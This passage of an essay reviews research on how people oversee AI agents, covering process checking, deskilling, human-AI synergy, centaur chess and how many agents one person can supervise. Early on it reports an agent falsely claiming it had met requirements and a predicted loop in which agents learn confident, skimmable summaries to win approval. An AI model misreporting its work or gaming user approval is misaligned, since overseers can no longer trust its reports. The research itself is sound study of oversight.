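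A sensible-looking process is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers usually come from processes that look bad. Suppose 70% of an agent's answers are right, and its process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones (invented figures). Someone who sees a sensible process should then raise her confidence in the answer from 70% to only 71%. As models get better at planning, nearly every process will look sensible, and checking the process will help even less. In a study of everyday errands by He and colleagues, plausible plans similarly led people to trust an agent that was wrong.

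Supporting evidence has a similar weakness, because the agent chose it. One participant pointed out that citations lead people only to the agent's own sources, which gives them no way to check its answer against others. The ticks could also be wrong, because the researchers made the lists by hand from the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the list showed a tick beside it. The researchers suspect that these incorrect ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

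Assumptions are easier to check because a person can often reject one from her own knowledge. The biologist would correct "Assumes the laboratory has a suitable microscope" in a second, whereas the flowchart would only show a box for choosing a method. But a list can include only the assumptions that someone has recognised as assumptions.

People also changed their minds about what counted as correct. One person received five of six tuna recipes, noticed the missing one and decided that five was enough. Others added requirements after seeing the first results. A better model could make fewer mistakes and still fail to predict which shortcomings a particular user will accept.

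### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Watching an agent work narrows people's attention in another way. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 web pages with manipulative designs, such as ticked consent boxes and hidden terms. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching recordings of it. They could let the agent continue or stop the task.

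Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the pages, equally often on four and less often on two. They avoided it mainly by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, which is safe but leaves the task undone. However, they noticed slightly less manipulation than when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones."

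In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 pages and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors later did worst on those same five pages, avoiding between 25% and 82% of the manipulations. The agent left the difficult decisions to people who had been watching, and they often let it go ahead. These pages were also hard for people working alone, who did even worse on four of the five. The individual percentages are rough because each condition had only about 11 people per page.

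### Bainbridge's irony

A better display can direct the biologist to the right paragraph, but she still has to recognise that the method it describes won't work. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a task removes the practice this skill depends on. Designers automate the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leave them to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Failures usually happen in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal, but the operator now has less skill and may also have lost track of what the machine was doing. She becomes less prepared for failures as the automation becomes more reliable.

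Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success and train agents to get more of it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful checking even less likely. They predict this but don't present a case in which it has happened.

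An organisation could end up with unskilled reviewers even if it plans ahead. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that chooses how much human practice to pay for while an automated checker also looks for errors. The key condition is

∂²*m* / ∂*K* ∂*G* > 0

where *m* is the probability of missing an error, *K* is human skill and *G* is the precision of the checker. Extra skill makes a miss less likely, but the condition means that it helps less when the checker is better. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors that get past the checker. If the checker misses 20% of errors, she prevents another 10 in every 100 from getting through. If it misses 2%, she prevents only one, although her training is just as expensive.

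In Gan and Gan's numerical example, the organisation with the best checker pays for no routine practice. It detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but its staff detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. Training can't immediately make up the difference. If new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs. If staff became more suspicious and let false alarms rise from 5% to 20%, they would detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of any real organisation.

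### Programmers learning with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks in 35 minutes with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

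According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67% (*d* = 0.74). The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are the most relevant to oversight. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

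The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
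| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked how it worked | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who had AI but wrote their own code scored about as well as those without AI, which suggests that writing the code yourself protects learning. But the two highest scorers let the assistant write the code and then studied it, so it is possible that understanding depends more on effort than on who wrote the code. With only two people, this could easily be luck. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable programmers may have asked more questions.

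Asking the assistant for explanations also has a risk that the quiz could not detect. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real coding sessions, describes developers who relied on the assistant to diagnose faults, explain the code and check whether it was correct. If the assistant has misunderstood the task, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding, and the developer has no independent way to find out.

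Other research supports the general result. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option of requesting it, then without it again. Those who had requested help did worse in the final round, and making help cheaper led people to use it more. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed signs of practising with AI improved more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers suggest that qualifying for such contests filters out people who let AI replace their practice. In both studies people decided for themselves how much AI to use, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of people who chose to use it more.

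All of this concerns skills people were still learning. A student who has always had an agent write her proposals may never learn to recognize a weak one, but that doesn't mean an experienced biologist will forget how.

### Doctors after routine use of AI

The main evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

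Before doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so the doctors may have mainly missed less serious growths.

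The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who used AI and doctors who didn't, so something else that changed over those six months could be responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possibilities. The review found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study.

A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from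 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have stopped looking as carefully without losing the ability to do so. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their skill. A count that leaves out the smallest polyps could also miss a decline mostly in small growths.

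A temporary loss of attention would be easier for the biologist to fix than a loss of skill, but it would do the same damage while it lasted. She checks the agent's proposals while she relies on it, so her situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors than to that of the Norwegian doctors in their final phase.

### Keeping in practice

The law requires regular practice in some professions. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. But hours of practice measure ability only indirectly. In another study they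 cite, pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft better than they kept the mental skills that manual flying requires. Similarly, a biologist might still write well after losing the habit of asking whether an experiment could fail.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies for people who oversee agents:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The user records her own view before seeing the agent's |
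| Better-timed decisions | The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Monitoring the overseer | Someone plants known errors and counts how many she catches |
| Training | She regularly does the task without AI |
| Workload | She takes breaks, works in shifts or rotates between tasks |
| Role design | The person who checks the work doesn't benefit from approving it |

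Planting errors is the most direct of these methods, because it measures whether checking works. But it is also workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff. Asking people to record their own view first is the closest to mixed-initiative design, since the biologist would have to decide what her aims should be before reading the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

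They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions she has to follow as they happen. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that the damage to people's skills will last, and the Norwegian trial partly supports the objection. A second objection is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated that better alignment would do this, and that training on users' preferences can't make oversight unnecessary if users prefer fluent answers to correct ones.

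### Do authors catch more errors?

Regular practice without AI takes time away from other work. Mixed-initiative design might avoid this by making practice part of the job, because a biologist who chooses the aims and methods keeps using the judgement she needs for checking. Making these choices might also help her check the resulting proposal, since she would know what each part was meant to do. This second claim is central to the case for keeping people as authors, but no experiment appears to have tested it directly by comparing how many errors people catch in work they helped to make and in work they only received.

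*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reviewed 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that measured how well people understood code they had written themselves.

The closest test is *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their code. The other used a chatbot that gave only general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group later scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. Novices who used the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. People who understand a program poorly should find it harder to spot its faults, but the experiment didn't count the faults participants found.

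*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers and found that understanding of AI-assisted code depended on having written it or on shared team conventions, not on seniority. However, the behaviour associated with accepting fewer bugs was careful reading, which people can do without having written the code.

Other evidence suggests that taking part in the work isn't enough to catch the AI's errors. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom where people used AI to turn articles into short videos. Of the 15 major errors in their videos, 11 came from the AI, as did 15 of the 19 minor ones. The creators had accepted these errors and filmed them before an editor pointed them out. The study doesn't report how many other errors the creators had already removed, so it shows that people can work closely with a draft and still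 miss its errors, but not that the editor was the better checker.

People may not remember which parts they made. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants came up with ideas and elaborated on them, with or without AI at each step, and later tried to recall where each part had come from. Compared with when they had done both steps themselves, their odds of correctly identifying who had written an elaboration were 65% lower when AI had supplied only the idea and 63% lower when it had supplied only the elaboration. Participants also overestimated how accurate their memories were. If the biologist mistakes the agent's sample size for her own, she may see no reason to check it.

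A direct test would give each author and a second person the same draft, with the same errors planted in it, and count the errors and false alarms from each. The second person would need as much time with the material as the author had spent making it, or the experiment would measure familiarity instead of authorship. The researchers should also record who had decided each passage. Authors may be good at catching errors that conflict with their own decisions, such as a budget that leaves out equipment their method needs, but no better than anyone else at catching errors in the parts they let the AI write. They might be worse at finding their own mistakes, because they know what they meant to say. If so, the biologist would still need a colleague to read the proposal, however much of it she had written.

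## Whether a person and AI together do better than AI alone

Even if authors catch more errors than other readers do, their involvement could make the work worse. Suppose reviewers score grant proposals out of 100. The biologist gets 70 when she writes alone and 76 when she writes with an AI tool, but an agent working alone gets 80. The tool helped her, but she would have scored higher by submitting the agent's draft.

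Augmentation is the gain over the person alone, and synergy is the gain over whichever of the two does better alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write these as

augmentation = P(person + AI) − P(person)

synergy = P(person + AI) − max[P(person), P(AI)]

where P is performance. In the example, augmentation is 76 − 70 = 6 and synergy is 76 − 80 = −4. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, these are effect sizes of 0.6 and −0.4.

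The two measures differ only when the AI is stronger than the person, because otherwise both compare the pair with the person working alone. To show synergy, an experiment therefore has to test the AI alone as well. Many don't, including the experiments on questions and rewrites by Maier and colleagues.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers converted each comparison into an effect size and calculated a weighted average. Because one experiment can supply several effect sizes from the same participants, they treated those as related in their statistical model rather than as independent evidence.

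Most of the AI in those experiments did non-generative tasks, such as classifying images or predicting an outcome. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
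| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171, from 54 experiments |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The 2026 synergy figure is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests, because fewer than one in eleven of its effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the figure to −0.20. The intervals for the two years overlap, so the figures don't show that synergy has fallen. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

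The averages are a poor guide to how any particular tool will perform. In the 2026 analysis, chance differences between samples could not explain about 93% of the variation in augmentation and 94% in synergy. The experiments covered different tasks, people and systems, and some measured speed while others measured accuracy or creativity. Some pairs probably beat both the person alone and the AI alone, while others did much worse than −0.35.

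The type of task explains part of this. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was −0.27 for decisions, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks such as writing. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks was not. That gain was estimated from 34 effect sizes, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) calls the creation results "unambiguously positive", which is too strong. A grant proposal is a creation task, so the biologist has slight reason to hope for synergy.

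These experiments also tested a narrow kind of cooperation. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision, which is closer to approving an agent's work than to sharing a plan in which either can take the lead. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect could be a large gain or a substantial loss.

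Dividing the work looked better in 2026, when experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and synergy. But nobody randomly chose which experiments would divide the work. Researchers may divide it mainly when a task splits easily, or when they already know what each side does well, and either could produce the better results. The statistical evidence for the link with synergy is also modest (*p* = 0.031), and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they examined. Testing ten irrelevant factors at the usual 0.05 threshold gives about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to matter. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to give similar people the same task and AI, and randomly assign some of them to divide the work.

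AI agents running on GPT models did most of the work for the 2026 analysis. They followed citations to 15,495 records, judged 2,403 of them promising from the title and abstract, read those papers and extracted the numbers from the 420 that qualified. A Claude model checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A sample of 30 papers with no errors is still consistent with errors in up to about 10% of all papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check and want larger, independent audits. The analysis excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, so results on the newest models tend to enter it late.

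### How a person can lower the score

Suppose an AI answers 80% of questions correctly, and a person sees each answer and may change it. She can improve the result only on the 20% it gets wrong, and can harm it on the other 80%. The pair's score is

*p* − *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* is the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules, and *b* is the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. If she overrules 10% of the correct answers and corrects 20% of the wrong ones, she loses 8 points and gains 4, and the pair scores 76.

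To match the score this AI gets alone, she has to be four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she has to be 19 times as likely. Even if she corrected half of that AI's mistakes, she would lower the score by overruling more than about 2.6% of its correct answers. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the same asymmetry in chess, where a weaker player has few chances to improve a strong program's move and many to spoil it.

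When a person accepts a wrong answer from the AI, the pair does no worse than the AI alone, because the AI would have given that answer anyway. But the person misses a chance to improve on the AI, and someone who is better at the task than the AI can do worse than she would have alone. One cause is automation bias, which Macnamara (2026) describes as favouring information from an automated system over a human expert even when the system is less accurate.

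An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in the 2024 analysis shows both outcomes. The setup and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

People judging reviews were barely better than chance, and would have scored 73% by accepting every AI answer. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In their 2024 data, synergy averaged +0.46 when the person was stronger alone and −0.54 when the AI was. If pairs had performed halfway between the person's level and the AI's, synergy would have been negative in both cases.

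The benefit found when the person is the stronger partner may not hold for generative AI. In the 2026 analysis, pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Augmentation and synergy are the same thing when the person is stronger, so this finding casts doubt on whether skilled people still get the large benefit seen with the birds. One possible reason is that mistakes are harder to spot in a fluent paragraph than in a picture's label.

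Skill may not be enough, because people also need to know how good they are. Tong summarises a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made predictions with help from a risk-assessment algorithm. Participants could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the algorithm to match its performance. Evidence conflicts on whether explanations from the AI help with this. They made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in the 2026 one.

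A person can still improve a stronger system's work if she has information it lacks. The biologist knows that her laboratory has no suitable microscope, so she can safely overrule a method that needs one, however good the agent is at choosing methods. If she changes the draft only for reasons like this, she corrects mistakes without making much else worse. Rewriting passages because she would have put them differently makes her more of an author but may lower the score.

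### How the advantage faded in chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with a machine that is better than they are. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player can consult a chess program (an engine) during the game. In the later freestyle format, teams could combine people and engines however they liked, and these teams became known as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in tournaments held between 2005 and 2008.

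The advantage is less clear when the moves themselves are compared. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from about 2013, used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from those tournaments and a similar number by engines alone. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice. On two measures of the average size of mistakes, they did slightly worse than the engines. The tournaments gave players different amounts of time, so none of the three comparisons is entirely fair.

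Chess skill mattered little once players could use engines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) followed 112 players through conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments, and engine tournaments, in which people chose and tuned the engines but did not play. In conventional games, a rating about 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points. In centaur games, the rating made almost no difference. Draws rose from 39% of conventional games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

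Some people were still consistently better than others at choosing, tuning and working with chess engines. This ability was unrelated to their ordinary chess skill, or even negatively correlated with it. Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude that as machines improve, the human contribution can move from choosing moves to choosing and managing the tools that choose them.

That role has since shrunk as well. The Marginal Revolution blog post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes how the human's job had mostly been to decide which program to follow when programs disagreed. Engines then became so strong that for years this no longer made sense. The choice mattered again once engines of very different design appeared, but a program now makes it.

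In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines, nearly every top game is now a draw. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, draws made up 75% of games in the 25th world championship and 93% in the 30th. The share was 87.5% in the 32nd, partly because one competitor lost 13 of 16 games. Players may still be adding something to their engines' play, but with so few wins, the results can't show it.

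Shoresh's own experiment suggests that the people had something to contribute, but that it was hard to use well. The experiment combined Maia, a program that imitates human chess players, with the much stronger engine Leela, and a third component decided which of them to follow. The simulated team showed a high potential for synergy, so even a weaker player sometimes has the better move. It is hard to know when, and a person at the board may be worse at judging this than a trained program.

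*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an article by a former tournament winner, calls the game a canary in the coal mine for other fields, but chess differs from the biologist's work in two ways. Perfect play in chess may well lead to a draw, which would leave a person nothing to add, while there is no such limit on how good a proposal can be. Chess players also agree on what it means to win, while the biologist has to decide which question is worth three years of work. A stronger agent doesn't settle that for her the way a stronger engine settles a move.

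### Choosing the AI to compare with

Synergy depends on what the AI could have done alone, which researchers can easily underestimate. Luan, Sun and colleagues, in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), argue that most studies of AI creativity give the model only one attempt, although creative work usually involves revision. They asked 102 pairs of people, and also pairs of GPT-4 agents, how to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, what to do about disruptive staff parties and how society could save water.

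In one version, the first agent proposed an idea of 50 to 100 words, and the second criticised it and scored it out of 10. The first agent then revised the idea until it scored 10, which took about four exchanges. In another version, both agents proposed and criticised. Trained judges rated 1,212 ideas. Both kinds of AI pair produced more creative ideas than human pairs on every problem. Their ideas were also more creative than a single AI's on the cafeteria and water problems, but not on the staff party problem. Results for usefulness were more mixed, and agents with separate roles had the clearest advantage on the water problem.

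The experiment had no pairs of a person and an AI, so it doesn't show whether a person would have improved or worsened the agents' ideas. It also had no people working alone, and groups often produce less than their members would separately. The single AI answered once without revising, so the AI pairs' advantage may come from revision rather than from having a second agent. The judges rated ideas one at a time, so their ratings don't show whether the AI pairs kept arriving at similar ones. Still, a model's first attempt is probably too weak a baseline for studies of a person and AI working together.

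Many studies of mixed-initiative systems don't compare the system with a person or an AI working alone. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 papers on tools for exploring data through interactive charts, all described as mixed-initiative. Only eight made such a comparison. Seventeen used interviews with potential users, which show whether people like a tool but not whether it outperforms the alternatives.

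The designers' reasons for sharing the work explain some of this. Sixteen papers described systems meant to be faster than a person alone, and ten described systems meant to be more accurate than an AI alone. No paper described a system meant to be faster than an AI alone. For most of the twenty years the review covers, no AI could do the whole analysis, so the person was the natural comparison. Monadjemi and colleagues expect the burden of proof to shift, and ask designers to show that a shared system beats an AI alone on some measure, which could be ethical.

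The AI that a person and AI together have to beat is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

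Few experiments can keep up with that pace. Luan and colleagues collected their human data in December 2023 and published in August 2026. A team that showed synergy with an agent from October 2025 would know little about whether the synergy still held a year later. But the best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects, so the person is still the stronger partner in plenty of freelance work. The index doesn't test professionals who use the agent, who might do better than either alone.

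### What a lower score might buy

Defenders of mixed-initiative design can accept all of this and still argue that four points is an acceptable loss if it keeps the biologist in control. Vaccaro and colleagues partly agree. They write in the 2024 analysis that augmentation is a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They also point out that average accuracy hides rare mistakes that do great harm, such as a missed cancer on a scan. A person who lowers the average may still be worth including if she prevents some of those mistakes.

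They suggest weighting each kind of error by its expected cost. Suppose the AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, two of them serious, and the pair makes 24, one of them serious. If an ordinary mistake costs 1 and a serious one costs *c*, the totals are

AI alone: 18 + 2*c*

Person and AI: 23 + *c*

The pair does better whenever a serious mistake is more than five times as harmful as an ordinary one. A false claim that could lose a laboratory its funding seems likely to be that harmful, but a clumsy sentence is unlikely to be.

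It is hard to find out whether the person really halves the number of serious mistakes. An experiment would need about 2,300 cases in each group to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1%, far more than most of the studies of oversight have had. The benefit can't be assumed, because the biologist might spend her effort on rewording and approve the false claim along with everything else. Her involvement would then lose the four points without protecting against serious mistakes.

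Control may also be valuable apart from the errors it prevents. A scientist who stays in control might keep her skills, feel that the work is hers, or propose an experiment that no model would have suggested. Researchers could measure some of this value by showing her the draft she wrote with AI and the draft the agent wrote alone, each with its expected score. They could then vary the gap between the scores to see how large it has to be before she submits the agent's draft. They would also have to count her hours, which a comparison of scores leaves out, and follow her for long enough to see whether her unaided work gets worse.

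Her answer would reflect only how much worse a result she would accept, and other people may be affected too. If she accepts a lower score on her own proposal, she bears most of the loss herself. A doctor who overrules a more accurate system to keep their skills up puts the patient at greater risk, and the patient might accept much less added risk than the doctor would.

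## How many agents one person can direct

A biologist who works closely with one AI tool on a proposal may get less other work done, as well as losing a few points on the proposal itself. In the same time, a colleague who delegates could have one agent drafting a proposal, another analysing data and a third summarising papers. Researchers use the term "fan-out", which comes from studies of people controlling several robots, for the number of agents one person can keep usefully at work.

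### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by how long a person can neglect it, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), described how to measure the number of robots a person can run. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula as

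fan-out = *N* / *I* + 1

*N* is the neglect time, how long an agent can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *I* is the interaction time, how long a person must then spend with it. The fraction is the number of other agents the person can attend to while the first one works, and the 1 is the first agent. The times below are illustrative.

| Way of working | Unattended | Attention needed | Fan-out |
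|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with short tasks | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Agent with long tasks | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 5 |
| Writing tool that shares authorship | 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 1.5 |
| Agent with short tasks, barely checked | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 21 |

An agent that can work six times as long doesn't let the biologist run more agents if its output takes six times as long to check. The writing tool takes up four of every six minutes of her time, which doesn't leave enough for a second tool of the same kind.

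The last row shows that a high fan-out is no evidence of control, because she can always run more agents by looking at each one less. The neglect time also depends on her standards, since she can leave an agent alone for longer if she will accept a rough draft than if she wants every claim to be right.

Crandall and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a real robot in a condemned building. The robot performed better when people told it what to do at each junction than when they gave it a series of points to follow. But with junction-by-junction instructions, its performance also fell much faster once they turned to playing Tetris. The study had only eight participants, all of whom had driven the robot before.

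### Waiting and switching

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes each agent needs attention just as the person finishes with another. Suppose the biologist has five agents that run for an average of 20 minutes and then need an average of 5 minutes of her time, with both times varying at random. In a standard queueing model, each agent waits about 6 minutes for her each time, and the five do as much work as four that never have to wait. She is idle for a fifth of the time, because sometimes none of them needs her.

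Switching between agents lowers the limit further. If she needs 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each interaction takes 7 minutes and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.9. Longer runs reduce this loss because she switches less often. If each agent runs unattended for 120 minutes and then needs 30 minutes of her attention, the same 2 minutes lower the fan-out only from 5 to 4.75.

Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements of single robots could predict how well 24 people would manage three. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes, people whose robots needed frequent instructions finished sooner than predicted. They had placed robots in different areas and ignored any that had nothing nearby to collect. This worked because any robot could do any of the jobs. The biologist's agents have different jobs, so she can't ignore the one working out her budget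 just because another is doing well with the literature.

Later robotics research found that such formulas tend to overestimate how many robots a person can manage. One reason is that neglect time depends partly on how long the person thinks the robot can work unattended. People will check an agent too often if they trust it too little, or come back too late if they trust it too much.

Programmers who run several agents face similar limits. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a Microsoft research organisation, eight of whom usually ran three sessions at once. One had given 20 agents small, separate jobs, but none of the others had ever run more than eight. The developers often didn't notice when an agent had a question or hit an error. One developer with five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".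 Another found that when agents worked on overlapping code, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

The researchers then built a tool that planned which jobs could run side by side, kept a summary of each session and flagged agents that needed attention. Sixteen developers used it for one 20-minute set of jobs and did another set without it.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
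|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Jobs finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising | 2.6 | 4.0 |

The tool did not significantly change how much control participants felt they had or how successfully they thought they redirected the agents. The tasks left out reviewing and merging code, which may take up much of the interaction time in real projects. The experiment therefore shows that a better display can help people keep more agents busy, but not that people can properly check the agents' work.

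### The speed limit

However many agents she has, the biologist's own share of the work limits how much faster the whole can go. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original work that a person must still do, and *s* is how many times faster the AI does the rest. If a proposal used to take someone 40 hours and she must still do 4 of them, *h* is 0.1. An AI that does the rest 10 times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and one that does it 100 times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster. No AI can make the job more than 10 times faster, because her 4 hours remain.

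Adding more agents doesn't raise this limit, because each additional proposal needs another 4 hours from her. If she also has to spend 4 hours checking what the AI wrote, the limit falls from 10 to 5. Once the AI is 100 times faster, making it faster still can speed up the whole job by only about 9%, whereas halving her share from 4 hours to 2 would double the limit. A designer who wants to keep her as the author should therefore try to help her decide faster, for example by showing her two budgets side by side instead of describing the difference.

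Anthropic has already reached this limit. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company says that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and that human code review had become a new bottleneck. It cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity.

### How people direct agents now

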